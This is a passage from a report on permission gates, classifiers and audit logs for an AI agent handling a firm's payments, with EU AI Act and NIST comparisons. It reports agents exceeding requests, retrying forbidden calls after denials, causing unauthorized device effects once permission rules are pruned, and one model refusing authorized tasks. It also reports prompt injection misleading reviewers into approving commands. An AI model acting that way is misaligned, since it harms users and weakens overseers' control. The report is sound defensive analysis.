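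OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different choice for Codex, a reviewer that receives relevant tool outputs as well as the agent's visible messages and can look up missing facts. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to more untrusted text. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teaming sometimes misled it into approving commands, but they don't say whether tool outputs were the cause.

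### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

An independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), gave a far worse result than Anthropic's. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, permitted scope or level of risk was not, with tasks such as deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs. The prompts led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones.

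Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts behind this figure. Of 142 unauthorized actions, 115 went through. Combined with the paper's rates, these counts show that the classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 and missed 64 (70.3%). The other 51 were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier, so a better one would not have stopped them.

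A stricter classifier would also have blocked more authorized actions, and it already blocked 31.9% of those it reviewed. Its decisions seemed to depend partly on how dangerous an action looked. The overall miss rate was 94.4% for the narrowest requests and 77.6% for the broadest, while false blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

These are five miss rates from four tests of auto mode, with the last two rows from the same test:

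| Unsafe calls in the test | Misses |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Real cases of going beyond the request | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only calls the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all changes | 81.0% |

Anthropic changed auto mode between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably matters more. An overall miss rate is an average, weighted by how common each type of unsafe call is. If 10% of the firm's unsafe calls resembled the ambiguous tasks and the rest resembled Anthropic's real cases, the rate would be

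0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% ≈ 23%

With an even split, it would be 49%. A firm that doesn't know its own mix therefore can't rely on either published figure.

OpenAI's results also depend on which cases are included. Its reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including deletions and data tampering lowered the figure to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional missed cases too minor to block.

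Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the test was too easy for these models to show how much the classifier adds.

Classifiers struggle with ambiguous requests partly because they don't know what the user wanted. Agents tend to guess what the user meant. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents requests with varying amounts of detail and turned off confirmation prompts. The agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. They were much more likely to choose the wrong target when it was described vaguely, and signs that a mistake would spread barely made them more cautious. When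 a request is ambiguous, it is better to ask the user what they meant than to have a classifier guess too.

In other cases, it is unclear what the command will do. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful code. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval step. The test used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's own model might do better or worse.

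Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows the approving model what changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same approver was worse at recognizing both dangerous and safe commands, allowing harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocking 61.8% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

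The method works for files because the system can discard the copy, but it can't run a bank transfer on trial. The firm could still have the gate prepare a draft that shows the payee's registered name, the fee and the day's new total before anyone decides. Wu, Chen and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt, for example by writing code that does nothing harmful until it leaves the sandbox.

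Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, test the gate independently of the agent's behavior by asking it directly about calls that a task doesn't need. In one banking task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment, and the unneeded calls include redirecting another standing payment to an attacker. An ordinary test would reveal that the gate allows this only if the agent happened to try it. Results for the five defences they tested, including auto mode, also changed when they repeated the same questions, so the firm should run such a test more than once.

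### Dividing the uncertain calls

The evidence favors choosing who decides according to what information is missing and how bad a mistake would be. For the firm, the division might look like this:

| Situation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wants to send the staff list to an unapproved address | Refuse, with no override in the session | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| A new supplier's first invoice arrives | Ask the manager, showing the account and where it came from | The manager knows whether the firm ordered anything |
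| The manager says "sort out the printer's account" | Have the assistant ask what the manager wants | The request itself is unclear |
| The assistant drafts a reply to a new customer | Use the classifier | There are too many replies for a person to read carefully |

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes settings that support a similar division. A "deny" rule blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and an "ask" rule for a specific command always prompts the user. The classifier itself has hard denials, which no user request can override, and soft denials, which do not apply if the user has described the exact action. A limit the user states only in conversation is weaker, because the harness may later drop that message to shorten the transcript.

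Although most calls may go to the classifier, Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, which makes this advice more important.

### After a block

A block should leave the agent with a permitted way to continue. When auto mode blocks a call, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the decision. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

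Telling an agent why its action was blocked probably helps it find another way to do the task. In a test of Caper by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. Caper undid the change and told the agent why, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself. Agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 17.6% without an approval step. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of undoing the damage. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which gives it less help in finding an alternative but also reveals less about the rules.

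The agent also needs a limit on how often it can retry after a denial. Auto mode returns to asking the user after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total. Suppose an agent keeps trying new versions of a forbidden call, and the gate misses each one independently 17% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 43% within three attempts and 98% within twenty. Real attempts are not independent, but a limit of twenty is too high for payments. The firm could stop the assistant after its first denied transfer to an unknown account.

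A limit on total denials can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 5,000 permitted calls produce about 20 false blocks. If the firm's assistant made 20,000 calls a day in one session, it would reach the limit about four times a day. OpenAI instead stops the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 within the last 50 reviews, so occasional false blocks don't add up to a stop.

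What happens when an agent reaches the limit matters most when nobody is supervising it. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run that reached the limit. Under the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. A firm that leaves its assistant running overnight would therefore need its own way to stop it, such as having the gateway suspend the bank key after repeated denials.

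People also need a way to correct a false block without weakening the gate for later calls. In Codex, a user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. At the firm, the manager could use this to release the printer's payment without also allowing the next request to pay a new account.

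## Judging the evidence for deployment

The manager can correct a single false block, but a reviewer must decide whether the assistant should handle real payments. The reviewer has an audit of the routes, tests of the log and several counts, and a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in another.

### The acceptance table

Before testing starts, the firm should write down each claim, the result that would support it and the events that would void it. The claims and caps below are invented for the payments assistant, and the last three thresholds come from the statistical methods described earlier.

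| Requirement | Exact claim | Evidence | Threshold | Assumptions | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | No payment or email leaves without the gate's approval under the current rules | Closure audit, and failure experiments with test accounts | No open route, and nothing gets out in any experiment | The list of routes is complete | A new tool, credential or network route |
| Log integrity | Nobody can change an anchored entry undetected | Trial edits, deletions and cut endings on a copy of the log | The accountant detects every change | The firm can't alter the accountant's anchors | A missing anchor |
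| Log completeness | Every payment the assistant made in November has a log entry | Comparison with the bank's statement, plus a one-cent test payment outside the gate | The test payment is the only mismatch | The statement covers every account the assistant can use | A gap in the bank's data, or a new account |
| Unsafe executions | Fewer than one session in 1,000 has one | 2,995 sessions | None | Sessions are independent and resemble future work | A new model, rule or type of work |
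| Bypass attempts | Fewer than one session in 100 has one | The same sessions, using the model provider's copies of the calls | At most 20 sessions | As above, with the definition fixed in advance | A new model or definition |
| False blocks | Fewer than one task in ten has one | 200 ordinary tasks | At most 12 tasks | The tasks are a random sample | A new model, rule or classifier threshold |

The threshold for bypass attempts is 20 because, if the true rate were 1%, an average of about 30 sessions would be affected, and the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be less than 5%.

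The firm deploys the assistant only if every row passes, and a row without a result counts as a failure. If the true rate in one of the last three rows is at or above its cap, the assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing that row, and therefore at most a 5% chance of being deployed. However, requiring every row to pass also means that a good assistant will fail more often. If it has an independent 80% chance of passing each of those three rows, it passes all of them only about half the time.

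If a row fails, the firm can also choose a narrower deployment. For example, if the assistant fails the row on unsafe executions, the firm could let it draft payments for the manager to make. The firm would then be making a different claim, which needs its own table.

### A good average with a broken rule

Suppose the firm runs a longer test of 20,000 sessions and finds three unsafe executions. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.039%, well below the cap of one in 1,000. But the tester revoked the assistant's access in only three sessions, and a waiting email still went out in all three, so the revocation rule failed every time it applied. The firm should refuse this assistant despite its low average rate. The assistant fails the requirement in the first row of the table because the failure experiments include a revocation.

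*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) demonstrated the same problem with agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. After a model upgrade, developers often delete instructions that the new model no longer seems to need. The researchers simulated this with four models and twelve skills for devices such as door locks, cameras and heaters. They deleted a clause whenever the agent could complete its authorized tasks about as well without it. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the clauses and left 31 of the 48 shortened skills with no clauses.

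Some of the deleted clauses were permission rules. The camera skill, for example, had required everyone sharing a room to consent before anyone could stream from it. Everyone had consented in the tests used for pruning, so deleting this rule did not change the results. Zhan and colleagues then repeated each authorized request with one fact changed, such as a resident's consent. The shortened skills led to 265 unauthorized effects in 432 of these trials, compared with 38 for the full skills. All four models had still completed authorized tasks at rates within the allowed margin.

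More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If a condition holds in every test, an agent that checks it and an agent that ignores it can produce identical results. The firm's pairs of forbidden and permitted tasks avoid this problem if they cover every rule.

### Two conditions that do not trade

Zhan and colleagues accept a shortened skill only if it meets two conditions for every model:

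*U*(shortened) ≥ *U*(full) − 10 percentage points

*E*(shortened) = 0

*U* is the share of authorized tasks that the agent completes, and *E* is the number of unauthorized effects in the trials with a changed fact. Every planned trial must also have exactly one result, so that nobody can pass by leaving out bad results. The researchers set the 10-point margin before the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer who saw a 14-point drop could decide that 15 points was acceptable.

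A gate outside the model reduced unauthorized effects to zero for all four models but still failed the joint test. With the gate and a shortened skill, GPT-5.6-sol completed 27 of 36 authorized tasks, compared with 34 for the full skill, a drop of 19.4 points. The model never proposed the missing actions, mostly because it refused, so loosening the gate would not have helped. When the researchers also explained in the prompt who was responsible for what, GPT-5.6-sol completed 31 tasks and all four models passed, although one more failure would have put GPT-5.6-sol outside the margin.

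The rule doesn't let a higher completion rate make up for violations, because the two conditions measure different things. A higher completion rate shows that the agent is better at permitted work, but it doesn't give the agent permission to do anything else. The people harmed by violations may also not be the ones who benefit from better performance. A resident whose camera streams without consent gains nothing from a more reliable thermostat. Matching the full skill's violations isn't enough either, because the full skill may already be unsafe. One model produced 36 unauthorized effects when using the full skill.

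A firm can reasonably accept more errors in exchange for fewer wrongly blocked calls if the errors are minor, reversible and paid for only by the firm. Suppose one gate lets through two €20 errors a day and wrongly blocks 80 calls at €4 each, which costs €360 in total. Another lets through three errors and wrongly blocks 40 calls, which costs €220. The firm could sensibly choose the second gate, provided it set those costs before seeing the results and both gates meet the separate limits on serious harm.

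Zero unauthorized effects is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Each model had 108 trials with a changed fact, but they came from only twelve skills, which Zhan and colleagues treat as the independent units. Even if the twelve were a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with failures in up to 22% of skills. A firm that adopts this rule should therefore require enough trials as well as a count of zero. The count also depends on how a protected effect is defined. In one trial labelled unauthorized, the gate allowed a model to set a room to 24 °C, which did not count because the protected effect was a setting of 25.5 °C.

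### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. An assistant that only handles a small firm's email and invoices is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the firm used it to screen job applicants.

The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

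The amendment left the five articles most relevant to agents unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it safely.
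- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires deployers to do the same, to assign competent people to oversight, and to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

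None of these articles requires every action to pass through a gate. A stop button satisfies part of Article 14, but a person may press it after the agent has sent the money. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, anchors or comparison with outside records. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorized third parties who try to alter a system's use or outputs, which seems to cover an injected email but not an administrator who rewrites the log. Article 15 also sets no maximum rate of violations and doesn't specify which accuracy metrics to use, though a provider could report false blocks as one of them.

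These general terms leave room for disagreement about what counts as compliance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough for Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends that evidence of oversight under Article 26 name the reviewer and specify what triggers an intervention, and says an organizational chart doesn't show that oversight works.

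### What the technical standards require

The closest match to the gate requirement is control AC-25 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. It calls for a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three conditions, including that it is always invoked. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the control is in none of the low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls that organizations start from. An organization can therefore implement a whole baseline without a reference monitor.

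The three logging controls are also less strict than the firm's table. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, but the organization may decide to do nothing more. Shutting the system down is an optional enhancement, so a firm that wants payments to stop when logging fails has to select it. AU-9 requires the organization to protect the log from unauthorized changes and to send an alert when one is detected. Cryptographic protection, write-once media and separate storage are optional. AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took a specified action. Digital signatures can provide this evidence, but the shared keys in aiAuthZ could not.

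| Text | Complete mediation | Tamper evidence for the log | Cap on violations | Bound on false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Not specifically | No | No |
| AC-25 | Yes, for the policies the organization chooses | No | No | No |
| AU-5 | No | No | No | No |
| AU-9 | No | Partly, with cryptography optional | No | No |
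| AU-10 | No | Partly, for specified actions | No | No |

NIST is also developing guidance on applying this catalogue to AI, in a project called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). The planned use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems. The draft for predictive AI, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that an organization already has the moderate baseline in place. If the guidance for agents starts from the same baseline, it will have to add AC-25 to require complete mediation.

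Sharif's draft log format is more specific about tamper evidence, but it covers only the log, and a draft doesn't bind anyone. A firm that wants all four requirements therefore has to put them in its own contracts.

### Who tests and who keeps the evidence

The supplier, the firm and an outside tester can each check different things. The supplier has the gate's source code and can run millions of test decisions through the gate. The firm knows which accounts, scripts and people could reach its money. An outside tester has less reason to want the gate to pass but depends on the other two for access.

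The choice of test cases can matter as much as the tester's honesty. Auto mode's miss rates, for example, varied widely with the cases used. The outside tester should choose some of the cases and keep those cases secret from the supplier until the test. The firm should set the thresholds, because it will bear the losses.

The AI Act often lets providers assess their own systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), product manufacturers can also avoid outside assessment if their product law offers that option and they have applied standards covering all the AI requirements.

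If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the EU's AI Office is responsible for it, and the European Commission delegates the tests to approved assessors. The provider pays the assessor directly, which could create some pressure to be lenient, but the Commission assigns the work and can take it away from an assessor that performs it badly. A small firm buying a system could copy part of this arrangement by choosing the tester itself, even if the supplier pays.

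The people under examination should not control the evidence. NIST warns that users with privileged access who are being audited may block the audit or alter its records. At the firm, the administrator who runs the gateway could be such a user. The accountant should therefore hold the anchors, the signed acceptance table and a copy of the test results, and should get statements directly from the bank.

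Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that a provider or deployer controls, so if the supplier hosts the gateway, the firm may have no log of its own to keep. The firm should ask for a contract that gives it a daily log export and the right to test the live gate. It also needs notice before any model update, because an update invalidates the last three rows of the table.
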